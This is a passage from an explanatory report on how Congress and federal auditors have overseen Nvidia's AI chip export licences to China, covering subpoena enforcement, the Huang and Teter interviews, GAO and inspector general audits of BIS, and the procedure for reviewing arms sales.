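The Senate's civil enforcement law, 28 U.S.C. 1365, has a gap for the same kind of case. It does not apply to federal officials acting in their official capacity, unless the official's objection is personal rather than a governmental one authorized by the executive branch. The Senate could use the law if Lutnick refused to testify because he feared incriminating himself, but not if the White House directed him to refuse on grounds of executive privilege. The difference may matter in practice, since EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the White House had at first directed him not to attend.

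The Senate could try suing under the general law that lets federal courts hear cases arising under federal law. House committees have to sue that way, and judges have disagreed about whether they may. The suits are also slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, under a settlement and after Trump had left office.

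### How the Nvidia inquiry began

The inquiry grew out of suspicions about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer in Singapore, which had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reports that US officials have alleged that a Megaspeed executive with whom Jensen Huang had an intimate relationship was in contact with Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that such contact had "never crossed my mind".

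On November 4, the Republican chairs of House Foreign Affairs, House Intelligence and the Select Committee on the CCP asked Huang to attend a closed briefing. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline compiled from news reports and official statements, gives November 11 as the deadline for his reply. The chairs wrote again on November 12, this time also to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Kessler, according to the Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Within five days Huang and Teter agreed to come voluntarily, so the committees did not have to subpoena them.

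A fourth House committee joined the next day. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce* describes letters in which Brett Guthrie, the committee's Republican chairman, asked both organizations for briefings by December 2. He cited the committee's authority over interstate commerce, which includes supply chains and much of the American AI industry.

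Lawmakers also told Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve their records on chip exports to China, and to confirm by November 17 that they had given the necessary orders. Their letter, dated November 11 and published by the Senate Banking Committee, covered licensing decisions, discussions between departments and the Megaspeed investigation. It specifically listed Teter's August 2025 correspondence with Kessler and any records of proposed fees on chip sales among the records to preserve.

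A preservation demand mainly makes it easier to punish the holder of a document for later destroying it, because the holder can no longer plausibly claim not to have known that Congress was interested. It does not oblige anyone to hand the document over. On December 1, Scott issued demands covering Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports*. The demands probably came too late for some of Huang's messages. He testified that he routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether that included those with Trump, NPR reported.

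### Who was in the room

By November 30, House Republicans had cut the Intelligence Committee out of Huang's interview, even though its chairman had signed the invitations. *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026) cites Democratic sources who said their party had no part in the decision. *Democrats object to NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s closed-door interview on Capitol Hill* (St. George, 2026) reported that on the morning of the interview, Democrats were still protesting their exclusion. The public complaints came from Democrats, although Republicans on the committee lost their place too.

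Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar led the questioning with the ranking Democrats on their committees, according to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026). Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, met Huang for 45 minutes the next day, outside the sworn interview. The public knows only what Himes told reporters afterwards about that conversation.

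Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours on December 1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page transcript, a combined average of about one per page.

The number of gaps in Huang's memory is poor evidence of evasion by itself. He has 60 direct reports, and a chief executive may well not know why a colleague blocked a particular customer. Some of the gaps are harder to explain, such as his not recalling whether he held a US security clearance. But a subpoena can still produce very little information, because a prosecutor who wanted to charge a witness with lying about his memory would have to prove that he did remember, which usually takes a document or another witness.

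### What the inquiry revealed about licensing

The main disclosure about licensing came from Teter on December 2. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), around early 2026 Kessler sent Teter the national security conditions that BIS was proposing for H200 sales to China. Teter passed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested changes. He combined their views into one position and, at Kessler's request, joined a call between US government departments to present it.

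Exporters often negotiate license conditions with BIS, and they may know better than officials which ones a customer can meet. A condition that no buyer could meet would amount to a denial. But it seems unusual that the foreign buyers here commented on draft safeguards against their own misuse of the chips, and that an exporter's lawyer spoke for them while departments were still deliberating.

The committee's heading for this item, which said that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions, went further than its text. ByteDance was not among the buyers that the committee identified in November as on the Pentagon's list of such companies, and some of the others may have been added only after the drafts circulated. The summary also does not establish that BIS accepted any of the proposed changes. To find out, a committee would need to compare the draft Kessler sent with the final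 conditions, both of which are in BIS's files.

It is also unclear which conditions Teter meant. He may have seen the general requirements in the January 2026 rule, or terms that BIS later attached to individual licenses. According to Lotz and Pantazi, Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Teter had testified that he had direct access to shape export control rules before Commerce issued them. That would suggest Teter meant the January rule. But Teter gave his interview to House committees, so Kim was probably relying on someone else's account. As of December 5, the committees had released Huang's transcript but apparently not Teter's.

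Teter did explain why the little-known firms Maginfra and New Matrix appeared on Nvidia's applications, which the November license data had not made clear. He confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the firms to facilitate H200 purchases. When asked about reports that the firms might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. Under the January rule it does, because a license covers a particular buyer and use. If a licensed internet company passes an H200 to a military laboratory, the chip stays in China but goes to a user that BIS did not approve.

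Members also asked whether Nvidia had bought favorable treatment. Meeks noted that Trump allowed H200 sales a month after Nvidia donated $25 million toward his White House ballroom. NPR reported that Huang testified the donation and the decision were unrelated. The timing gives committees a reason to look for records of the decision but does not show that the donation influenced it.

### Huang's defense of selling to China

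Like David Sacks at the White House, Huang has long argued that America benefits when China depends on American technology. In the interview, he said that selling China Blackwell chips, which are newer and more powerful than Nvidia's H200, would also be good for America.

Mast rejects the argument because the chips could have military uses. He compared them to fighter jets and bombers in an interview described in *Top Republican alleges larger Nvidia China scandal* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). Mast also said that Huang had assured lawmakers he did not want to sell China the most advanced American chips, and that he did not believe Huang. That assurance may be compatible with the answer on Blackwell in the transcript if Huang expects Blackwell to be outdated by the time he could sell it, but the answer at least explains why Mast was suspicious.

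Events in 2026 offer each side some support. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports suggest that Chinese leaders shared Huang's view of what dependence would do, but also that they would not allow the dependence to last. The interviews could not resolve this disagreement because it concerns how China will behave, not what Nvidia or BIS did.

### What the inquiry revealed about smuggling and compliance

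Members learned more about Nvidia's own safeguards. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said Huang acknowledged evidence of AI chip smuggling after repeated questions, and contrasted this with his earlier denials. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported his defense that Nvidia had not known. He said Nvidia follows the law and requires its customers to do the same, but its chips pass through server makers, data centers and cloud companies, with "too many points of leakages" along the way.

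Huang also testified that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and found nothing to support the smuggling claims. He said he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025, and that he did not know why it had stopped. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Teter knew more, because he had ordered Nvidia's block on companies in the Megaspeed executive's network himself in October 2025. But he indicated that Nvidia may not have told the equipment manufacturers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. If it did not, one of the blocked companies could have kept buying Nvidia chips inside another firm's servers. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

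Gaps like these are consistent with Huang's claim of ignorance, though they do not excuse it. They are also weak evidence about H200 licenses. The suspected Megaspeed shipments went through Southeast Asia without a license for China, while the H200 sales went to buyers whose names BIS had seen. A committee could tighten licensing considerably without stopping unlicensed shipments, or stop those shipments without tightening licensing.

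Licensing and enforcement are most closely connected in the Megaspeed investigation, because Kessler was responsible for both. BIS opened the case in 2024. Teter testified that in 2025 he asked Kessler about Nvidia's "strange issue" with Megaspeed, and that Kessler directed him to the enforcement officials handling the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing investigation.

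Commerce later paused its work, and the Justice Department took over. Lawmakers suspected that Nvidia had interfered. Teter's testimony confirms that he approached the investigators after speaking to Kessler, but it does not show that this had any effect. Public Trust Tracker cited unnamed sources who said that Kessler told his staff to handle the case "strictly by the book" and that Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request. In a joint statement on November 17, 2026, the two departments said that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. Justice had announced no charges by December 1.

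After Huang's interview, a Republican senator demanded the letters that Commerce had sent Nvidia, Gioino reported. The letters could help show what the company knew. A specific warning about Megaspeed would undercut Huang's defense, while vague or missing warnings would turn attention back to Commerce.

### Has Kessler answered?

Kessler testified about the BIS budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, 2026, and his prepared testimony appears in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He does not appear to have testified there again by December 5, although the three House chairs had invited him on November 12. Their November 17 announcement listed dates for Huang and Teter but did not mention him. He could have briefed members privately.

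An ordinary hearing in July produced the first official confirmation that H200 shipments to China had begun, when Kessler mentioned "minimal exports," according to Legis1, a congressional news service. On February 24, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, had told the same committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). A member who asked only about completed sales would not have learned of the approval that Nvidia disclosed the next day.

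These facts were useful, and nobody needed a subpoena to get them. But both were about quantities, and by July BIS had been issuing H200 licenses for months. When Kessler testified, the public did not yet know that he had shared draft conditions with Nvidia, so members had little reason to ask about it.

Mast has since accused Kessler of helping Nvidia evade export controls and called him "the one that's guilty in all of this". Commerce replied that Kessler had strengthened controls, citing a rise in penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, Caputo and Curi reported. The increase is a fair answer to the claim that BIS ignored violations, although one or two large cases can account for much of a year's total. It does not explain why Kessler asked an exporter to present its customers' views to other departments. The department told Axios that Lutnick has full confidence in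 Kessler, according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026).

Mast could try to subpoena Kessler before the House's term ends in early January. Meeks could do so afterwards as chairman, with a Democratic majority. The Justice Department could also object to a subpoena for a private deposition. House rules generally bar agency lawyers from depositions, and the department said in 2019 that officials need not comply with subpoenas that exclude those lawyers. A committee could avoid that argument by summoning Kessler to a public hearing.

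### The subpoena vote on Lutnick

Senate Banking questioned Huang on December 3 at a hearing on export controls that was broadcast live. Scott promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". Warren told the committee that the main questions were how Nvidia had profited at the expense of national security and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang could answer questions about Nvidia's actions but could not explain the government's reasons.

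Lutnick could, and the committee had spent three weeks trying to get him to attend. He backed out of a hearing scheduled for December 10, but agreed on December 2 to a closed-door interview after Scott threatened to compel him (Zimmermann, 2026, *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*). The next day, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would "voluntarily testify" in public on December 17 and had committed to answering the committee's questions.

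Despite the announcement, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, proposed during Huang's hearing that the committee authorize a subpoena in case Lutnick withdrew again. The committee approved the proposal by voice vote with no audible opposition, so there is no record of how each senator voted. Scott can now issue the subpoena without asking the committee again.

The threat appears to have worked even though a subpoena would have been hard to enforce. If Lutnick defied one, the Senate would face a reluctant Justice Department and the exception in its civil enforcement law. But he would be defying a committee run by his own party, on a subject where few Republicans seemed willing to defend him. The White House had joined the negotiations by then and may have decided that a hearing would do less damage than a public fight over a subpoena.

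The authorization covers only a failure to appear. If Lutnick attends on December 17 but declines to discuss his conversations with Trump, or says he will have to check what Kessler sent to Nvidia, Scott would need separate authority to compel an answer or obtain the documents.

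## What do government auditors find when they examine licensing to China?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can both read licensing files at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) without a committee subpoena. Since 2002, they have found little sign that BIS approved exports to China against its own rules, but they have repeatedly found that it checked few of the goods after they arrived and had done little to study whether its controls worked. No audit published by December 5, 2026, appears to cover the H200 licenses.

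### How an audit starts

GAO does most of its work because a statute requires it or a member of Congress asks for it. It gives priority to work required by statute, then to requests from committee leaders, then to requests from individual members. It treats chairs and ranking members alike, so a ranking member can start an audit without any votes from the majority. Fred Thompson did so as ranking member of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, and in April 2002 GAO sent him a report on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. An individual request from Senator Jon Kyl led to a January 2004 GAO report on what happened to sensitive goods after they reached countries such as China. GAO also audited computer and satellite exports in the 1990s.

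Inspectors general usually choose what to audit, but Congress can order a review. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000 required inspectors general to review transfers of sensitive technology every year until 2007, and they chose the subjects themselves. A joint follow-up by the departments' Offices of Inspector General lists earlier subjects, including licensing databases and foreign nationals' access to controlled technology. For 2006, six inspectors general chose exports to China, according to the Defense Department Office of Inspector General.

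### What auditors may see and publish

The subsection of the U.S. Code that gives committees access to license records also gives GAO access, within the limits of section 716 of title 31, the general law on GAO's access to federal records. Under that law, if an agency refuses a request, GAO can send it a formal demand. If the agency still refuses, GAO can report the refusal to Congress and later sue.

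GAO cannot sue for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence. The President or the White House budget director can also block a suit over internal deliberations or law enforcement files by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. As with committee requests, BIS could withhold an internal memo about a license more easily than the license application.

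GAO has rarely tested its right to sue. In 2002 it sued for records of an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, and a judge dismissed the case because GAO lacked standing. In 2017 Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue.

GAO's staff may give Congress information that a company submitted in confidence and anything in the license records that identifies an individual, but they may not publish either. GAO can therefore report publicly that BIS changed the conditions on a certain number of licenses and tell a committee privately which companies held them. The committee would then face its own limits on publication.

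The inspector general has a right to Commerce's records, and the Commerce Secretary may not stop an audit. But GAO is more independent. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who runs GAO and serves a 15-year term, while the President can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general across the government without that notice. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

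### Did BIS follow its own rules?

The best evidence on individual licenses comes from *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. Auditors randomly sampled 76 of the 17,801 applications BIS approved for exports to China between October 2017 and September 2022. For each one, they checked whether the licensing officer had verified the parties' names and addresses, classified the item correctly and consulted the other departments. They found no approval that broke the regulations.

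A sample of 76 cannot rule out a modest number of bad approvals. If 4 percent of the licenses, or about 700, had broken the rules, a simple random sample of that size would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of including none of them.

The test was also narrow. Auditors checked whether the buyer was on the government's lists of restricted parties and whether industry normally used the item for the stated purpose. An H200 sale to an unlisted internet company for training AI models would pass both checks, even if the company later let China's military use the chips. The sample ended a week before BIS issued its first rule on advanced AI chips.

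*U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened*, a March 2006 report by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, described two licenses that BIS approved even though all the reviewing agencies feared the goods would reach China's military. BIS approved them because the regulations gave it no grounds for refusal. The inspector general suggested that BIS consider a "catch-all" rule for goods that could help make conventional weapons but that it did not already control for national security reasons.

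BIS adopted a military end-use rule for China in 2007. The audit may have helped, but Commerce was also under pressure from Congress. The department had told the House International Relations Committee that it would close loopholes that let companies supply China's military without a license. In November 2006, the committee's Republican chairman, Henry Hyde, used GAO's export data to press the department to keep that promise.

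The 2024 audit dealt with advanced chips on one point, an exemption in BIS's October 2022 rule that let American companies share controlled chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States without a license. BIS argued that American companies needed the talent. The inspector general did not dispute the exemption but asked for a plan to limit leaks. BIS declined at first, citing public comments in favor of the exemption, although it had not asked the public about a plan. In August 2024 it accepted the recommendation and promised more outreach to companies. BIS had no program for testing whether the companies' internal safeguards worked.

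### Checks on goods that have arrived

BIS can check whether a buyer is following its license by sending an officer to inspect the goods, a visit called a post-shipment verification. For a license covering 75,000 H200s, the officer would go to a Chinese data center and try to confirm that the chips were there and the licensed company was using them as promised.

Such visits have long been rare. In its 2004 report, GAO counted 428 completed checks in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, equal to about 6 percent of the 7,680 licenses for China and other countries of concern. The true share of licenses checked was lower, because some checks covered goods that had not needed a license.

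Officials also learned less from the visits than they could have. They had attached conditions to 99 percent of these licenses, but 36 percent of the companies GAO contacted reported that nobody had asked whether they were meeting those conditions. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions. Three-quarters of the officials who had carried out checks told GAO they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics. GAO also found that China limited American officials' access to the sites. Commerce generally agreed to improve training, check compliance with license conditions, and have exporters send buyers those conditions in writing.

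Two years later the inspector general found five China licenses that required a post-shipment check. BIS had carried out none of them.

The most detailed evidence on China is in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS had approved 642 checks in China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024, and 99 of them remained open in its case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those. They had made most of the other 76 visits, but staff had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows five to ten days for that step, and half of these cases had been open for more than a year.

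The delays affected enforcement. In 13 cases staff had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on a watch list that BIS uses to screen later license applications. In five they had not opened a preliminary investigation. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system could not send reminders and supervisors had to check files one at a time. BIS then added the parties to the watch list, opened investigations, or both.

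The 642 checks covered about 7 in every 100,000 exports to China and Hong Kong. That figure is not comparable with GAO's 6 percent, because most American exports to China need no license. The annual number of checks rose from 84 in fiscal year 2020 to 174 in 2024, with a peak of 238 in between. The goods in the 23 missed checks were worth $1.75 million in total, far less than Nvidia's licensed sales to China. The inspector general removed the descriptions of those goods from the public version at BIS's request, so readers cannot tell whether any were AI chips.

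Kessler accepted the inspector general's two recommendations that supervisors track every check from approval to closure and report regularly to the head of enforcement. He disputed the conclusion that BIS had not done enough to enforce controls on China, saying the auditors had looked at only one part of its enforcement work. He also blamed weaknesses left by the last administration. The period audited ended before President Trump returned to office, but roughly the first 15 months fell in his first term.

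BIS also had trouble deciding where to send its officers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) concerned goods that might reach Russia and Belarus, but the inspector general also relied on it for the China audit. Most of the specialists auditors interviewed did not know about or use BIS's guide to choosing high-risk shipments. One searched exports from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. They searched millions of records for suspicious shipments largely by hand, with spreadsheets. BIS agreed with four of the six recommendations.

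Under the validated end-user program, which BIS opened to China in 2007, Chinese companies that BIS had screened in advance could receive controlled goods without a license if they agreed to inspections. The House Foreign Affairs Committee asked GAO to review the program. In September 2008, after visiting companies in Beijing and Shanghai, GAO reported that the United States had no agreement with China on inspections designed for the program and that BIS's inspection procedures were still in draft. GAO recommended suspending the program in China until the agreement and procedures were in place.

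Commerce objected that it could inspect under a classified 2004 agreement. GAO replied that this agreement required extra paperwork, which defeated the purpose of a program meant to make trade easier. The two governments reached a new agreement in January 2009, and GAO recorded its recommendations as implemented. The governments had been negotiating before GAO reported, so the audit may only have sped up the talks.

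### Staff and shared information

BIS does too few checks partly because it has too few staff. GAO found in June 2025 that the bureau's budget had roughly doubled since fiscal year 2013, but more than half of its new positions had gone to an office that protects American communications systems from foreign threats. The division that reviews export licenses had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over the decade to 2023, the number of applications BIS processed rose by 53 percent, to 37,943. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, and it stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after a year.

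The problem had probably worsened by 2026. Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) said staff departures and licensing delays were hindering the administration's goal of selling more AI chips abroad. In a July 2026 letter on BIS's staffing and enforcement, published by the Senate Banking Committee, lawmakers cited a June GAO report on staff reductions at selected agencies.

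GAO's 2025 audit also found that other departments had limited access to BIS's reports on how risky foreign buyers are. Only a few people at Defense and Energy could open the classified site where BIS stored the reports, and Energy did not always know that a report existed. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute procedure, because BIS would then have to share more information. A committee that obtained the departments' recommendations on H200 sales would therefore need to check whether a recommendation to deny reflected a serious objection or was a way to get information from BIS.

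Defense based its complaint about removed license conditions on seven licenses that its officials found while looking up precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It told GAO that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that in the other two they concerned goods or uses that were not part of the sale. These explanations are plausible, but Defense had no chance to test them before BIS removed the conditions. Because Defense supplied the seven examples, they don't show how often BIS removed conditions.

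The departments have not always been at odds. In 2002, Commerce, Defense and State all rejected GAO's main criticism, and in 2006 the Commerce inspector general judged that the departments coordinated adequately when resolving disputes over China licenses.

### Does BIS know whether the controls work?

For its 2002 report on chipmaking equipment, GAO interviewed more than 170 people in governments, companies and universities, and visited factories in China. It found that Chinese chip factories, which had been seven to ten years behind American ones in 1986, were now no more than two years behind. American officials had been trying to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best technology, and had already failed to do so.

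The regulations did not mention this goal. Since 1987, the government had not completed a study of whether China could buy equivalent machines from other countries, and it had never studied the combined effect of the sales on American security. GAO asked the departments to do these studies and either update the controls or find another way to protect the country.

The departments replied that GAO had misunderstood the policy and that their own analysis was sound. They denied that they aimed to keep China two generations behind, but in the same comments Commerce acknowledged that it limited certain exports to equipment two generations old. In 2025, lawmakers and officials were still arguing over a similar question, namely how well Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's.

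In June 2006 GAO reported that Commerce had never systematically evaluated its controls on dual-use goods, and that its watch list was incomplete. Commerce disputed the findings but did not address the recommendations.

More recently, senators asked GAO to study how effective BIS's October 2022 chip rule had been, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, was narrower, describing how BIS had written its three main chip rules and what companies thought of them. GAO analyzed 145 public comments and interviewed four chip companies, two trade associations and an outside lawyer. Companies complained that the rules were unclear and that foreign competitors faced looser ones.

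GAO made no recommendations in that report and said it had not assessed whether the rules achieved their objectives. BIS officials told GAO that companies were generally complying by submitting license applications, but this is poor evidence about smuggling because smugglers do not apply for licenses.

### What BIS does with the findings

Neither GAO nor the inspector general can revoke a license or delay a shipment, and BIS can decline to follow their recommendations. When GAO makes a recommendation, federal law requires only that the head of the agency tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done about it.

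Agencies can accept recommendations without carrying them out. In June 2025 Commerce accepted four from GAO, including one that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions. In December 2025 Commerce told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open. A senator could ask Lutnick about this on December 17 without relying on confidential documents.

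It can also be hard to tell whether BIS has acted on a recommendation. In 2006, GAO closed its 2002 recommendations as "not implemented" after Commerce wrote that it had started none of the requested assessments. In 2008, GAO concluded that Commerce had met the intent of its recommendation because Commerce now considered what China could buy elsewhere when deciding what to control. Commerce had also set up an office to study this.

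BIS has responded fastest when auditors gave it specific cases. It could act on 13 sets of unsatisfactory results before the audit ended, but it still needed new procedures to make the recommended change to how supervisors track checks.

Most audits arrive too late to affect the sales they examine. The inspector general's audits have been the slowest.

| Audit | Newest records in the main data | Published | Delay |
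|---|---|---|---|
| GAO on post-shipment checks | September 2002 | January 2004 | 1 year 3 months |
| Inspector general on China license approvals | September 2022 | September 2024 | 2 years |
| GAO on BIS staffing and information sharing | September 2024 | June 2025 | 9 months |
| Inspector general on Russia and Belarus | September 2023 | May 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Inspector general on checks in China | September 2024 | June 2026 | 1 year 9 months |

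In July 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General announced its audit of checks in China, which it published nearly two years later. BIS took three months of that time to reply to the draft. At that pace, if an audit of the H200 licenses began in December 2026, it would appear in late 2028. By then, Nvidia could have shipped every chip BIS had approved.

GAO's legal opinions take less time. Its opinion on BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule took six months. The administration did not immediately change its policy, but the law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations. A company that relied on the announcement has to consider whether a later administration might enforce the rule.

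Despite the delays, auditors can collect evidence that a committee would struggle to get. Few congressional staff could review hundreds of inspection files, survey enforcement officers and visit factories in China for one inquiry. A witness such as Kessler may also not know the answer, just as BIS's managers did not know about the 99 open checks. At a hearing before the audit, officials would probably have said, honestly but mistakenly, that the system was working.

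Meeks or Warren could ask GAO now for a narrower review, which might bring results sooner. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's data showed 21 approved license applications for H200-class chips, few enough for GAO to examine every one. GAO could compare the conditions that Defense, State and Energy recommended with those in the final licenses, and with the draft that Kessler sent to Nvidia's general counsel.

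## How does Congress review arms sales, and has it ever stopped one?

The Arms Export Control Act requires the President to notify Congress before completing a large weapons sale, which gives members time to pass a law forbidding it. Auditors, by contrast, usually report on an export license long after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, the House bill on AI chip sales, borrows from the arms sales procedure.

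Members of Congress have introduced roughly 300 resolutions against arms sales since 1974. Only one has become law, and it delayed a sale to Jordan in 1985 without prohibiting it. Lawmakers have had more success persuading presidents to change or drop sales than blocking sales by vote.

### What the President has to report

In a foreign military sale, the US government sells weapons to a foreign government. In a direct commercial sale, a manufacturer sells them to a foreign buyer under a State Department license. Nvidia's chip sales resemble direct commercial sales, except that BIS issues the licenses.

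Section 36(b) of the act covers foreign military sales, and section 36(c) covers direct commercial sales. The President must notify the House Speaker and the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees of any sale that reaches the values below, which come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

| What the buyer wants | Most countries (30 days' notice) | NATO and five other allies (15 days' notice) |
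|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
| Other defense articles or services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Design and construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Firearms (licensed sales only) | $1 million | $1 million |

The five allies are Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. The government cannot issue its formal offer, or the license for a commercial sale, until the period ends. The period runs in calendar days and continues during a congressional recess.

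Notices of government sales must be unclassified, apart from certain details whose release would harm national security, so the public can usually learn which weapons a foreign government wants to buy. By contrast, the quantities on Nvidia's license applications stayed confidential until Mast published them in November 2026.

Congress set the $14 million threshold in 1981 and has not raised it for inflation, so it now covers sales that are smaller in real terms. In 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 27 to 23 for a bill that would raise that threshold to $30 million and raise the threshold for close allies from $25 million to $105 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight*. That December, Mast introduced his bill that would require more notice of chip sales.

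BIS must already notify Congress of some exports. The arms sale notification requirements cover major defense equipment on the Commerce Department's control list, and BIS must also notify Congress before issuing certain licenses for semiautomatic firearms worth $4 million or more. Neither requirement covers AI chips.

Congress can also follow a weapons sale after the review period. If the chair and ranking member of either committee ask, the President must give 30 days' notice before shipping weapons from a government sale. For ten years after the original notice, the President must also report, at least 45 days before delivery, any upgrade that makes the weapons more capable than Congress was told.

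### Holds before the formal notice

The State Department usually consults the two committees before sending formal notice. The practice began in February 1976, when the Defense Department promised Congress classified advance notice of proposed sales. Since 2012 the committees have had 20 to 40 days for this informal review, depending on the weapon and the buyer. They see applications for commercial licenses even sooner, because the State Department forwards them when it receives them.

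During the informal review, a committee's chair or ranking member can ask questions or place a hold on the sale. The State Department's inspector general wrote in 2020 that the department "generally will not formally notify" a sale while a member has a hold on it. No law requires the department to wait, and the inspector general noted that it could proceed anyway.

Holds give ranking members more influence over arms sales than they have over chip licenses. Under the Export Control Reform Act, Meeks and Warren can ask to see license records, but they have no customary right to delay a license. A hold also lets an administration settle objections without a public argument that might offend the buyer.

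A lawmaker's hold can delay a sale even when the president belongs to the same party. In 2023 Senator Robert Menendez, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to clear the Biden administration's sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. The administration sent formal notice of the $23 billion sale in January 2024, after Menendez had given up the chairmanship and Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

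### Getting a vote

Once Congress receives formal notice, any senator can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The Foreign Relations Committee then has 10 calendar days to report it to the full Senate, or five days for government sales to NATO members and the five allies. If the committee does nothing in that time, a supporter can make a motion to discharge, which asks the Senate to take the resolution away from the committee.

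The Senate can debate the discharge motion for at most an hour. If the motion passes, the Senate can move to the resolution, with up to 10 hours of debate and no amendments. Each step needs only a simple majority, so a minority cannot block the resolution with a filibuster, and the majority leader cannot keep it off the floor.

The House has no equivalent motion. A resolution gets priority there only after the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it, so the committee's majority can prevent a vote by doing nothing. The House can also change the procedure. In July 2019, it suspended the statutory rules for the rest of that Congress and let only the committee's chair, or someone the chair chose, call up a resolution, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*.

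Senators can still get a vote after the review period ends. In April 2026 they voted on a sale that the administration had notified Congress of in February 2025. Congress can also block a sale at any time before delivery by passing an ordinary law, for example by adding a ban to a spending bill. But once the government signs a contract, cancelling it can cost money and damage relations with the buyer.

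### *INS v. Chadha* and the two-thirds requirement

Congress originally had more power over arms sales. Under a 1974 amendment, it could block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but does not go to the President. The Supreme Court made that power unusable in 1983, in a case about deportation.

Jagdish Rai Chadha was a foreign student who had overstayed his U.S. visa. Immigration law let the Attorney General suspend a deportation but allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel the suspension. The House canceled six of the 340 suspensions the Attorney General sent to Congress, including Chadha's. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the House had in effect legislated, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto.

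A concurrent resolution against an arms sale met only part of the *Chadha* test, because it had to pass both chambers but did not go to the President for signature or veto. Two weeks after that ruling, the Court also upheld decisions striking down a legislative veto that required both chambers.

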